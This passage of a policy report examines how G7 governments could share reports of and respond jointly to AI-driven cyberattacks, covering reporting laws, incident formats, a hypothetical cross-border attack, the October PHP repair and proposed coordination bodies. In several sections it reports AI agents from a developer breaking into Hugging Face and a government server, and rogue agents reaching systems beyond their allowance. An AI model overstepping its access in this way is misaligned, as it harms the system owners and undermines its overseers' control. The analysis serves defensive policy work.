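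A single recipient can become a bottleneck. Services Australia's inbox was a single entry point of a kind, and the email sat there for almost 36 hours. A central store of reports would also attract spies, because it would describe unfixed flaws. The sensible arrangement for a G7 scheme is one national office that receives reports day and night and is responsible for telling the others, so that the company only has to file once.

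California's law allows officials to pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. According to Davis Polk's summary, New York's regulator may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments. Neither state takes part in the G7, so unless they pass reports to Washington, the US government could attend a G7 meeting without having seen a report that state law required.

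#### Protection for the reporter

Most of these laws keep reports from the public. California exempts them from records requests, and even the versions sent to legislators may omit trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without company names. CISA can use a federal programme for critical infrastructure information to protect voluntary reports from disclosure. Business groups have written to Congress asking it to renew the wider law on sharing cyber information for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

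Penalties encourage reporting, but only weakly. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report. The law defines "large" as having more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer is more likely to fear being sued after an honest report than being fined for not reporting.

### Common formats

If the French and Canadian forms contain different questions, officials lose time converting one into the other. Two international bodies have published formats that the G7 could borrow from.

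The OECD's format, from February 2025, is for AI incidents of every kind, from a biased hiring tool to a hijacked agent. Its 29 criteria, only seven of them compulsory, cover matters such as the system involved, the harm and who suffered it. The OECD separately defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. That category could have included OpenAI's alarm of 27 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. The format is good for comparing cases afterwards, but much less useful to somebody trying to stop an attack, who needs network addresses and file fingerprints.

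The Financial Stability Board's Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), published in April 2025, is a form for reporting operational failures at financial firms, including cyberattacks. A firm fills it in at the start, middle and end of an incident, adding detail as it learns more. The form has a machine-readable version, so a bank that operates in four countries could in principle complete each report once for all four. National authorities decide whether to adopt FIRE, what triggers a report and when it is due.

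FIRE is the better starting point for reporting an attack in progress because it allows for an incomplete first report. It would need two additions from the OECD's list: which model was involved and whether a person was directing it. Both should accept "unknown" as an answer.

Agencies already have a shared vocabulary for the technical part of a report in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Mascellino reports that CISA built ATT&CK into the reporting form it released on 9 November, to help the agency link attacks that would otherwise look separate. If one AI agent got in through a poisoned dataset and another by guessing a password, the reports would use different codes, and an analyst in Tokyo could look up both.

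### An invented attack in three countries

In a hypothetical case, criminals direct an AI agent to attack a storage service run by an American cloud provider, whose European head office is in Frankfurt. The agent steals a password there and uses it to break into the systems of a large French bank and its Tokyo subsidiary, which has its own banking licence.

In this timeline, everyone follows the rules as they stood in early December 2026 and uses all the time the rules allow. Hour 0 is 09:00 on a Tuesday in Paris, which is 17:00 in Tokyo and 03:00 in Washington.

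| Hour | Event | Public body that learns of it | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The French bank notices an intruder | None | |
| 2 | The Tokyo subsidiary finds an intruder and reports it | Japan's Financial Services Agency | The agency expects banks to report at once |
| 5 | The French bank classifies the incident as major | None | Starts DORA's four hours |
| 9 | The bank sends a first notice | France's banking supervisor, which passes it to the European Central Bank | DORA |
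| 12 | The cloud provider discovers that someone stole the password | None | The CIRCIA rule is not in force |
| 36 | The provider's Frankfurt office sends an early warning | Germany's cybersecurity agency | NIS2, 24 hours |
| 48 | The AI developer finds that the criminals used its model | None | Starts the European code's five days |
| 81 | The bank sends a fuller report | France's banking supervisor | DORA, 72 hours after the first notice |
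| 84 | The provider sends a fuller notice | Germany's cybersecurity agency; also CISA, if the CIRCIA rule were in force | 72 hours |
| 168 | The developer reports | The EU's AI Office | The European code |

By the evening of the second day, the Japanese and French governments each know of an intruder at a bank in their country, and the German government knows of a stolen password. The supervisors in Paris and Tokyo are the most likely to connect the incidents, because they oversee parts of the same banking group and have reasons to talk. The German warning went to a cybersecurity agency, which has no record of the Tokyo bank's problems.

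The United States fares worst of the countries directly involved. The stolen password came from an American company, which must warn a German agency but does not have to tell CISA. American officials might still hear informally on the first day, because large cloud providers often talk to the government.

There is no set time by which another G7 government would learn of the attack. Italy is the most likely to hear of it, because NIS2 requires national authorities to inform other affected member states and ENISA. The United Kingdom and Canada are not in the table. Unless a British or Canadian company finds the same intruder, their governments would have to rely on a phone call or news reports to learn of the attack.

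The G7 could improve this without changing companies' deadlines. Members could agree that any authority receiving a report of an incident that might affect other countries would send a short notice to the other members' contacts within three hours. The Japanese agency, which heard at hour 2, would then have to pass the information on by hour 5, four hours before the French bank sent its first notice to its own supervisor. Secrecy rules for bank supervisors would probably prevent the agency from naming the bank, but a message that an intruder was using a stolen cloud password would be enough for others to start looking. If each national form had a box to mark incidents that could affect another country, officials would know when to send a notice.

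### The case against faster reporting

Early reports are often wrong. Two hours in, the Tokyo bank may not know whether a criminal has logged in or a contractor has done so from an unusual place. If Japan warns six governments and then withdraws the warning, their analysts will have spent an evening on a false alarm, and after a few of these they may stop reading the warnings. Companies have made a related complaint about CIRCIA, and many commenters on the proposed rule asked for a narrower scope and less of a burden, Mascellino writes.

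A false alarm usually does little harm if the sender admits how uncertain the report is. Readers of a notice marked "suspected, unconfirmed, next update at 18:00" only need to check their logs. Services Australia spent two working days confirming OpenAI's claim, and nobody suggests it would have been better off receiving the claim only after someone else had confirmed it.

Overload is a more serious problem for victims' reports. If each of the 316,244 organisations in PwC's estimate sent CISA one report every five years, the agency would receive about 173 a day. Staff who had to read that many would miss some, and they wouldn't see the AI attacks first unless the form flagged them. Filling in forms for three regulators can also take an organisation's best engineers away from responding to the attack.

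The argument is much weaker when applied to developers' reports. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). An agency could read that many reports in a morning. The number would rise steeply if developers had to report every time an agent tried to access something it shouldn't have. Under a reasonable scheme, developers would therefore send a quick notice only when an agent had got into somebody else's system, and would summarize the attempts periodically.

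The strongest objection to rapid reporting is that reports can leak, and a leak cannot be undone. An early report may describe a flaw that the victim has not yet fixed, and each government that receives it adds people who might pass it on. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) recounts how word of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, got out early in October. Officials also worry about publicity. In September, government staff in Canberra feared that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready.

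A quick report doesn't have to give everyone the same detail. On 12 August, OpenAI could have told Services Australia exactly how its agent had got in, because the agency needed that information to repair the server. Other governments needed to know only that an OpenAI agent had entered a public website, and that they should ask the company whether the agent had visited any of theirs.

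## Responding jointly to an attack

The G7 has no police force or technical team of its own, so a joint response to an AI cyberattack means several governments acting at the same time or backing one another up. Their main options are to warn possible victims, get a flaw repaired, shut down the attackers' servers or accounts, help a victim state, name the culprit, and impose sanctions. G7 members have worked together on all of these, though usually in groups that left out at least one member and included other countries.

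### Who does what, and where AI companies come in

| Form of response | Who does it | Example involving G7 members | What an AI company could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared warning | Cybersecurity agencies and intelligence services | August 2025: agencies from every G7 country except France, with others, described how Chinese state hackers were breaking into telecoms networks | Signs that attackers are using its model |
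| Repair of a flaw | The software's maker, with the researchers who found the flaw | October 2026: British, American and EU agencies urged users to install the repair to PHP | Finding the flaw and checking the repair |
| Shutting down servers or accounts | Police, prosecutors and hosting companies | February 2024: police from six G7 countries and several others took down 34 servers of the ransomware gang LockBit | Closing the attackers' accounts |
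| Help to a victim state | Foreign ministries, agencies and contractors | December 2023: five G7 countries helped found the Tallinn Mechanism for Ukraine | A model that can analyse the attack |
| Public attribution | Intelligence services and foreign ministries | July 2021: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU issued statements about attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software | Records of who used its model |
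| Sanctions | Finance and foreign ministries | February 2023: the United Kingdom and the United States sanctioned seven members of the Trickbot gang | Refusing service to the people on the list |

Shutting down an attack can depend entirely on an AI company. If attackers are renting a commercial model, its developer can close their accounts without waiting for a court or a foreign government. Anthropic did so in September 2025, after it found a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Over ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, and it told victims and the authorities. When a developer's own agent carries out the intrusion, as at Hugging Face, the developer can stop the agent. Neither method works against an open model that attackers run themselves. Police then have to target the servers, which may be in a country that won't cooperate.

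A shutdown may not last, either. LockBit had a new website running within a week of the police operation, although by then the police had recovered keys that let some victims unlock their files.

AI companies could also do more to keep safety filters from blocking victims, as happened to Hugging Face. The companies and cybersecurity agencies could agree in advance which incident responders may use a model with those filters relaxed. This would be hard to arrange during an attack, because an attacker can also claim to be a victim.

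Attribution and sanctions take much longer. Microsoft disclosed the attacks on Exchange more than four months before the governments issued their statements. Even then, the United States blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security, while the EU said only that the attacks had come from Chinese territory.

Governments can respond faster when one of them has already named a culprit. In late October 2026 the FBI announced that North Korea was involved in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 9 November the G7 foreign ministers stressed the need for coordinated responses to North Korea's cyberattacks, according to *G7 Foreign Chiefs Vow to Cooperate over N. Korea's Cyberattacks*. Such statements may help to deter future thefts, but this one came after the money was stolen.

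### The finance ministers' plan for AI exercises

The G7's most definite plan for responding to AI cyberattacks is for its finance ministers and central bank governors to hold tabletop exercises. They met in Bangkok on 15 October during the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the exercises the next day. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on Reuters' reporting. Katayama said that deputy finance ministers had already discussed exercises on the most advanced AI models and that the ministers had now approved the idea.

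That makes the plan firmer than the high-level group, which France listed only as an option five days later. But these accounts come from remarks by Katayama and one of her officials, not from a text that all members adopted.

The exercises will simulate AI-driven attacks and test how well the financial authorities can respond. According to the Japanese official, the G7 will use the results to check existing procedures and revise its crisis manuals.

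Finance ministries and central banks are due to take part in the exercises, and private financial institutions may join them, depending on the scenario. In mid-October the dates, length, scenarios and final list of participants were still undecided, according to InternetUA. If the first exercise doesn't take place before the end of the year, it will fall under the American presidency of the G7.

None of these accounts mentions AI developers as possible participants. Suppose that, in the scenario, an AI agent moves money out of two Italian banks and then appears at a bank in Toronto. The officials would have to decide who can halt payments between the two countries, what each central bank should tell the public, and who should call the model's developer. Without the developer there, they could only guess what the developer could do. Inviting one or two developers would be an easy improvement,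 at least for scenarios in which the attackers use a commercial model.

### Earlier exercises and the guidance on collective response

The G7 Cyber Expert Group held cross-border exercises in 2024 and 2026, both of which assumed a large-scale attack on the financial sector in every G7 jurisdiction. The 2024 exercise involved 23 financial authorities and some private companies, according to the Banque de France. The 2026 exercise ended on 18 May, the day the finance ministers met in Paris. The group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) lists only public authorities as participants and does not specify whether the simulated attackers used AI.

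The group has not said what went wrong in either exercise. In its announcement, which the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) dates to 31 July, the group wrote that the 2026 sessions had tested "key improvements identified through previous simulations". The earlier exercises must have revealed some weaknesses, but outsiders can't tell what they were or whether the group has fixed them. Publishing a full list would help attackers, but the group could safely publish a few measurements, such as how long it took to reach every member, and compare them with those from the next exercise.

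The group has also adopted a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often and more consistently. Francis Brooke of the US Treasury said his department looked forward to deepening "practical cooperation" through the group as the United States prepares to take the G7 chair.

The EU rehearses on a larger scale than the G7 and in other sectors. About 5,000 experts took part in its Cyber Europe exercise on 10 and 11 June, which simulated attacks on rail and maritime networks, according to Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks* (2026). British representatives also attended. The two G7 exercises covered only finance, so they would not have prepared Japanese and Canadian officials to respond jointly to an attack on ports.

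For anyone who has to set up a joint response, the most useful document is the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* (2025). It contains ten non-binding principles for authorities and companies that want to respond together. They should agree beforehand on:

- what kind of incident activates the arrangement, and when to escalate or stand down
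- who the contacts are, and how to avoid a bottleneck if each member has only one
- which actions to have ready, such as disconnecting systems, restoring data or declaring a bank holiday
- what to say in public, for example by telling other members before publishing a statement
- how to keep working if the telephone network or the power fails

The group also notes that a larger membership leaves out fewer relevant people, while a smaller one acts faster and keeps secrets better. It suggests including outside companies that provide important services to the financial sector. A developer whose model many banks use could meet that criterion, but for AI cyberattacks the G7 would need to change it to include developers whose models only the attackers use.

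The guidance recommends realistic simulations as training under stress and treats tabletop exercises as useful preparation. By that standard, the plan announced after Bangkok is less demanding than the simulation the group ran in May. Talking through a crisis can't show whether a bank's backups work, though it can reveal that two ministries each expect the other to call the developer.

### The PHP repair of October 2026

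In the same week as the digital ministers' meeting, two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, needed an emergency repair. The repair tested how well governments and companies could coordinate. Researchers had used AI to show how dangerous the flaws were, though the attackers who tried to exploit them may not have used AI.

While fixing a problem found in a 2024 security audit, which Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for, a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws. Nobody could yet show how to exploit it, and the PHP security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and attributes it to how the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

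On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif, working with AI in an OpenAI programme to repair widely used software, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, as did another security company, Wiz, on 24 August. Three teams had found the problem within two weeks, so attackers might well find it too. The maintainers and researchers then kept the details secret for about ten weeks while they prepared the repair.

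| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | First recorded attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identifiers start circulating on online forums |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes a version containing the repair |
| 21 October, 13:40 | The PHP team releases the repair to everyone |
| 22 October | The release date the group had originally planned |

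TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes how the plan failed. Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research team, said people everywhere began looking for the flaws themselves after the leak. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies spread even though it quickly deleted the original. Chainguard had received the repair early so that its customers could update the moment it became public. It published too soon, which gave attackers about six hours to study the repair before most users could install it. Chainguard's chief executive didn't dispute the timing but objected to the Foundation's account.

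Before the repair was available, the NCSC and CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's institutions, told organisations to prepare to install it at once, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). CERT-EU added that those unable to install it should consider disconnecting their websites until they could. The US National Security Agency warned that attackers were "likely to weaponize" the flaws. By 22 October, the United Kingdom had taken more than 30 government services offline, and Dutch, German, Belgian and French authorities had shut down some of their websites as a precaution.

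Accounts of what attackers did next seem to conflict. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported "mass activity" shortly after the release, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* confirmed only that some exploitation had occurred. Both can be true if most of the activity consisted of scans and failed attempts. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that the defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

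It is harder to tell whether they overreacted, and Irei was still asking in December (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). The low number of known break-ins could mean that the shutdowns worked or that few attackers were ready. But taking a public website offline for a day or two was a reasonable precaution, because a working attack existed, a video of it was circulating and somebody had already tried to exploit the flaws.

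### What a G7 arrangement could have changed

The best opportunity came on 17 October, three days before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws that day, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The PHP team later said it might release the fix early if it saw evidence of attacks. An agreed way for a cloud company to report the attempt to the maintainers through a national agency could therefore have brought the release forward, but only if Amazon had recognised the attempt at the time and the fix had been ready. Companies often find the first attack only by searching old logs once they know what to look for.

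A G7 arrangement could have helped more reliably with preparation. InfoQ reports that operators spent much of 21 October working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had installed. An up-to-date SBOM would have shown them whether they ran PHP. The Cybersecurity Working Group has promoted SBOMs for AI systems, and its members could also require them for ordinary software that governments buy.

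The agencies could also agree on standard terms for anyone who receives a repair in advance. A sentence that gives the exact hour of release and bans publication in any form before then would make disputes like the one between Chainguard and the Foundation less likely. The terms would not bind anyone by themselves, but maintainers could refuse to send the next repair early to a company that broke the terms.

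G7 governments might achieve more than any of this by paying for a few more PHP maintainers, which would cost them very little. They too depend on PHP, whose security team has published 15 flaws since July and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI-assisted research has greatly increased the number of reports, but a person still has to work on every repair. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) notes that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages for the release.

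The G7 could not have prevented the leak, and telling seven governments about the flaws in August would have made an earlier leak more likely. Ministers also could not have installed the repair on private servers. The PHP team published updates for four recent versions of the language, but many servers run older ones. Their owners would have had to move to a newer version first, which can break a website.

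### Whether governments can act fast enough

The PHP fix came out less than 23 hours after the leak. When the leak began, it was late afternoon in Paris and midnight in Tokyo, so a meeting of senior G7 officials the next morning would have produced little before the fix was released. An automated attack may leave even less time, as the break-in at Hugging Face did.

The IMF's figures also show, according to Colliander, that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, software makers had barely repaired a flaw before attackers exploited it, up 20 percentage points from the year before. AI can shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, as EconoTimes notes, but a government still has to find the right official and get a decision approved.

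The NCSC's findings from the autumn support the view that most defenders don't need a government to act during an attack on known weaknesses, because good basic security is usually enough. That view is less convincing for PHP, because even a careful organisation had no repair to install before 21 October. An organisation with a list of its software and tested backups could still disconnect a website and restore it later. *After Black October* (Lojo, 2026) advised security teams to verify the repair after updating and look for signs of earlier attacks.

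Making decisions in advance can make up for some of the remaining delay. A duty officer who already has permission to take a government website offline doesn't have to wait for a minister's approval. A developer that has agreed on criteria with the police can suspend a suspicious account while it investigates. On the day of the Bangkok meeting, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said the Bank was working with banks on plans for recovering from a severe attack, because they can no longer assume that their defences will hold.

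Even closely regulated firms still have a lot to prepare. Sweden's financial supervisor examined 50 banks, insurers and other financial firms and reported in May that many did not meet EU requirements for digital resilience. Its findings included weaknesses in their plans for crises and recovery. Sweden isn't in the G7, but its banks follow the same EU law as French, German and Italian ones.

An automatic response to a false alarm could close a tax website on the last day for filing returns, or cut off a hospital that shares a network address with an attacker. Governments should therefore delegate the steps they can easily reverse, such as blocking an address for a day or suspending an account. A public accusation against another state is much harder to withdraw, so ministers can reasonably spend weeks on that decision while technical staff deal with the attack.

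## Deciding who coordinates and checking that follow-up happens

The duty officers and ministers who would respond to an attack work for seven national governments and the EU, and nobody has the job of connecting them. Governments have suggested leaving that job to the G7's four existing groups, adding the high-level group that France listed as an option in October, creating the "technology stability board" that Canada favours, or using a wider forum.

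| Arrangement | Powers | Likely speed in an attack | Who would be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four existing groups | None as groups, though many of their members run agencies or supervise banks | Hours within one track, perhaps days between tracks | AI developers and countries outside the G7 |
| High-level group | None of its own, but its members could give orders in their own ministries | Hours, if somebody can convene it at night | The same, plus most technical staff |
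| Technology stability board | Undefined; Canada wants it to evaluate models before release | Little help, because its work would come before an attack | Unclear, since Canada has not proposed a membership |
| Paris Call of 9 November | Voluntary promises by six countries and ten companies | Untested | Five G7 countries, the EU, China, Google and Meta |
| G20 | Voluntary principles | Slow, because the leaders meet once a year | AI developers and most smaller countries |

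### The existing groups, with or without a high-level group

There are good reasons to keep the four groups as they are. The officials in each group know one another and do similar jobs, and nobody has to negotiate a mandate. Problems start when information has to pass from one group to another. Suppose the Bank of England learns on a Saturday that an AI agent has got into a payment system. It can call the US Treasury, with which it chairs the Cyber Expert Group, but neither has a duty to tell the French cybersecurity agency, which may be dealing with the same agent in a hospital's systems.

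Liaison officers would be an easy way to fix some of this. Each group could invite one official from each of the other three, probably without needing a decision from ministers.

The G7 also has two older networks that show it can keep people on call. In 1997 the members and Russia set up a network of police contacts who are available day and night to help other countries preserve digital evidence, and dozens of other countries have since joined. In 2018 the G7 leaders created the Rapid Response Mechanism, through which members share information on foreign interference in their democracies. Canada coordinates it permanently, whichever member holds the presidency. France didn't name either network among the existing channels in October. The police contacts are the closest thing the G7 has to the duty officers that the four groups lack, although they look for evidence and don't warn hospitals.

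Liaison officers can pass on a message but can't settle a dispute, which is the best reason to have a high-level group as well. Italy's agency might want to warn every hospital in the country about a flaw that an American intelligence service wants to keep quiet. Or several governments might want an American developer to suspend a model that thousands of companies use. Working-level officials would have to refer either question upwards, and at present each would refer it to a different ministry. The French foreign minister was apparently thinking of problems like these when he called for new coordination in November.

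Sceptics can reasonably reply that senior people are slow to assemble. When it is 13:00 in Paris in winter, it is 07:00 in Washington, 21:00 in Tokyo and 04:00 in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Only an hour or two each day falls outside both sleeping hours and dinner time in all seven capitals. By comparison, OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to get from one process at Hugging Face to administrator-level access.

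So the group would be poorly suited to running the response to an attack. It could still be useful if it met when no attack was under way, agreed on who may share what with whom, and gave duty officers permission to act without it. A group that met only in emergencies would probably be worse than no group, because technical staff might wait for its instructions.

### Canada's technology stability board

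Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised a more ambitious idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, after speaking to other G20 countries about AI safety the previous Friday. BNN Bloomberg reported that his "technology stability board" would evaluate AI models before release. L'Écho de Laval's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026) adds that this would ensure the models suit their purpose. The idea was inspired by the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. A week before Solomon raised the idea, Carney had said that a similar body for technology would make sense.

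#### How the Financial Stability Board works

The board began as the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors created in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, so that regulators could share information. The G20 enlarged and renamed it in 2009, after the banking collapse. Its members now come from about two dozen economies, including China and Russia, as well as from the EU and international bodies such as the IMF. It has a small secretariat in Basel, Switzerland.

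The board can't order anyone to do anything. Its members look for weaknesses in the financial system, agree by consensus on how to deal with them and report to the G20. Each government then has to put the policy into its own rules. Members review one another's progress and publish the results, so a government that does nothing has to explain why. The board's best-known product is a yearly list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, but national supervisors make those banks hold extra capital.

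The limits of this method showed again in November, when the Financial Stability Board admitted in *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) that progress on a G20 plan for better cross-border payments would depend on how well governments and companies carried it out.

The board already works on some of the issues that Canada has in mind. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before they met in Bangkok in October (*FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2026). According to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026), the risks that the board highlighted included AI, private credit and volatile government bonds. A new body would have to agree with the board on who deals with AI in banks.

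#### Where the comparison fails

The Financial Stability Board works because its members include supervisors who can examine a bank's books and enforce the policies the board agrees on. An AI equivalent would start without supervisors who have that authority. If a technology stability board listed the five most dangerous AI models, it isn't clear who in Canada or Japan would have the power to act on the list.

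Solomon also wants his board to test every frontier model before release, although the Financial Stability Board has never inspected banks. Testing would require specialist staff, a lot of computing power, and either the developers' consent or a law that compelled them. Above all, it would need American cooperation, because most frontier developers in the G7 are American. Big international banks have their head offices in many countries, so no single government could leave the Financial Stability Board with nothing to monitor by refusing to cooperate.

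Even a well-staffed board that tested models before release would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. It also could not recall the cheap open models that attackers were already using in the autumn.

Canada could fairly answer that preventing attacks and responding to them are separate jobs, and that officials respond better when somebody has already measured what a model can do. The financial board's history also suggests starting modestly. The G7 began with a small forum for exchanging information and widened it ten years later, after a crisis changed governments' minds. A high-level group could play the same role. L'Écho de Laval noted that nobody had set up or announced the technology board by 22 September, and no public announcement had followed by 5 December.

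### The Paris Call

France moved faster outside the G7. On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 people, in Paris and by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Six countries and ten AI companies signed the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the countries as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face.

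In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed on "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" in several areas, including incident reporting. They also promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The French drafters seem to have drawn on the October chair's statement. Both documents describe frontier models, in almost the same words, as crossing borders in their development, deployment and impact, which makes their opportunities and risks inherently global. The October statement gave only the French presidency's view, but five other countries and ten companies endorsed that view three weeks later by signing the Paris Call.

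However, the signatories list the Hiroshima process and the G7's AI meeting at Evian among earlier efforts, but not the ministers' meeting of 20 October. That omission is a little odd if the Call was meant as the ministers' follow-up.

Macron wrote afterwards that participants had committed to sharing alerts *better* when a serious incident occurs. The summary at the top of Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) changed "better" to "faster". The October talks are easy to misread in the same way, by taking sharing to mean rapid reporting. Nobody had announced a deadline in either case.

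The Call's main advantage over the G7 is that developers signed it. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which were on opposite sides of the July break-in, have both now endorsed better incident reporting. If a government heard late about another break-in involving OpenAI, it could at least remind the company that it had signed the Call.

Its weakness is who did not sign, including five of the seven G7 countries. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or China. The United Kingdom is not among the six countries that signed either, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the call and thanked Macron for his work on international cooperation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

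CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, said that the declaration lacks teeth. The criticism has merit, because the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Defenders of such texts usually argue that voluntary promises can prepare the way for laws. In the EU, however, the law came first. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the voluntary code of practice for developers followed in July 2025.

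That same week, France looked to the EU rather than the G7 to punish an attacker. Open Magazine reports that the French government accused Iran of sabotaging refrigeration at about 700 supermarkets in October and said it would seek EU sanctions. Nobody has linked that attack to AI, but the case is relevant because the EU can freeze assets by law, while neither the G7 nor the signatories of the Paris Call can.

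### The G20 route

The United Kingdom wants to involve an even wider group of countries. It takes over the 2027 presidency of the G20, which consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency. He wants the members to agree on common principles and standards that give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026).

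Burnham says that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026). He also presents Britain as an honest broker between larger powers (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

By the end of November 2026, the plan was called the Manchester Compact. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an article in *The Economist*. That is more than 13 months after the G7 ministers' meeting.

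The best argument for coordinating through the G20 is that it includes China, whose companies make many of the open models that anyone can download. The G7 has no good answer to this argument, because no arrangement among its members can influence how those companies test or release their models.

The G20's broad membership is a serious handicap for sharing warnings about attacks, because a notice to every member about an unrepaired flaw would go to Russia and China, which G7 governments regularly accuse of hacking them. G20 members could still agree on what an incident is, or on what a developer should publish, without handing over anything secret. It therefore makes sense to negotiate standards in the G20 and exchange warnings in a smaller group.

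It is doubtful that even the standards are achievable. According to Sputnik, Burnham has conceded that a regime acceptable to both the United States and China won't be easy to build. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The G20's record is also limited. The United States stayed away from the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, where only five of the other members' 195 commitments were on AI.

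The British government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks in Manchester fail, Britain could reach 2028 with neither an international agreement nor a dedicated AI law of its own.

### What has happened since 20 October

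No G7 member had publicly announced a decision on the high-level group by 5 December. In their declaration of 10 November, the foreign ministers promised only more discussion of frontier models, and the finance ministers' exercises still had no public date.

The Japan–France talks of 5 November produced no new agreement and took place about a year late. 日本時事新聞 points out that after the previous round, in December 2024, the Japanese ministry said the next would take place in 2025. If two friendly governments can let a routine meeting slip by that much, seven could easily do the same with the meetings of a new group that has no secretariat.

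Work can also go without follow-up within a single presidency. In May, the digital ministers praised the new version of the Hiroshima reporting framework. Less than three weeks later, G7 leaders discussed incident sharing at Evian, but their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The Paris Call is therefore the only substantial step since October, and France took it with a different set of partners. But it shows that the French president cares about incident alerts, which makes a last effort within the G7 before the end of December more likely. Japan could also help when it hosts the Friends Group of the Hiroshima process in Tokyo on 17 and 18 February 2027, by asking members to name contacts as well as share values.

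A British exchange shows how little governments have been willing to specify. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether the government's G20 priorities would include AI-assisted cyberattacks, the cybersecurity of AI systems and the protection of critical infrastructure. In its reply of 27 November, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government mentioned "a broad range of AI-related priorities" without confirming any of the three, and promised details after the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

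### The American presidency in 2027

The United States takes the G7 chair on 1 January 2027. Because most of the developers are American, it could do more than any other member to make the cooperation work or let it lapse.

The United States has been publicly wary of international institutions in AI cooperation. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. This makes a technology stability board with a say over model releases very unlikely while the current administration is in office. The objection applies less easily to a list of duty officers' telephone numbers, which would be hard to describe as global governance.

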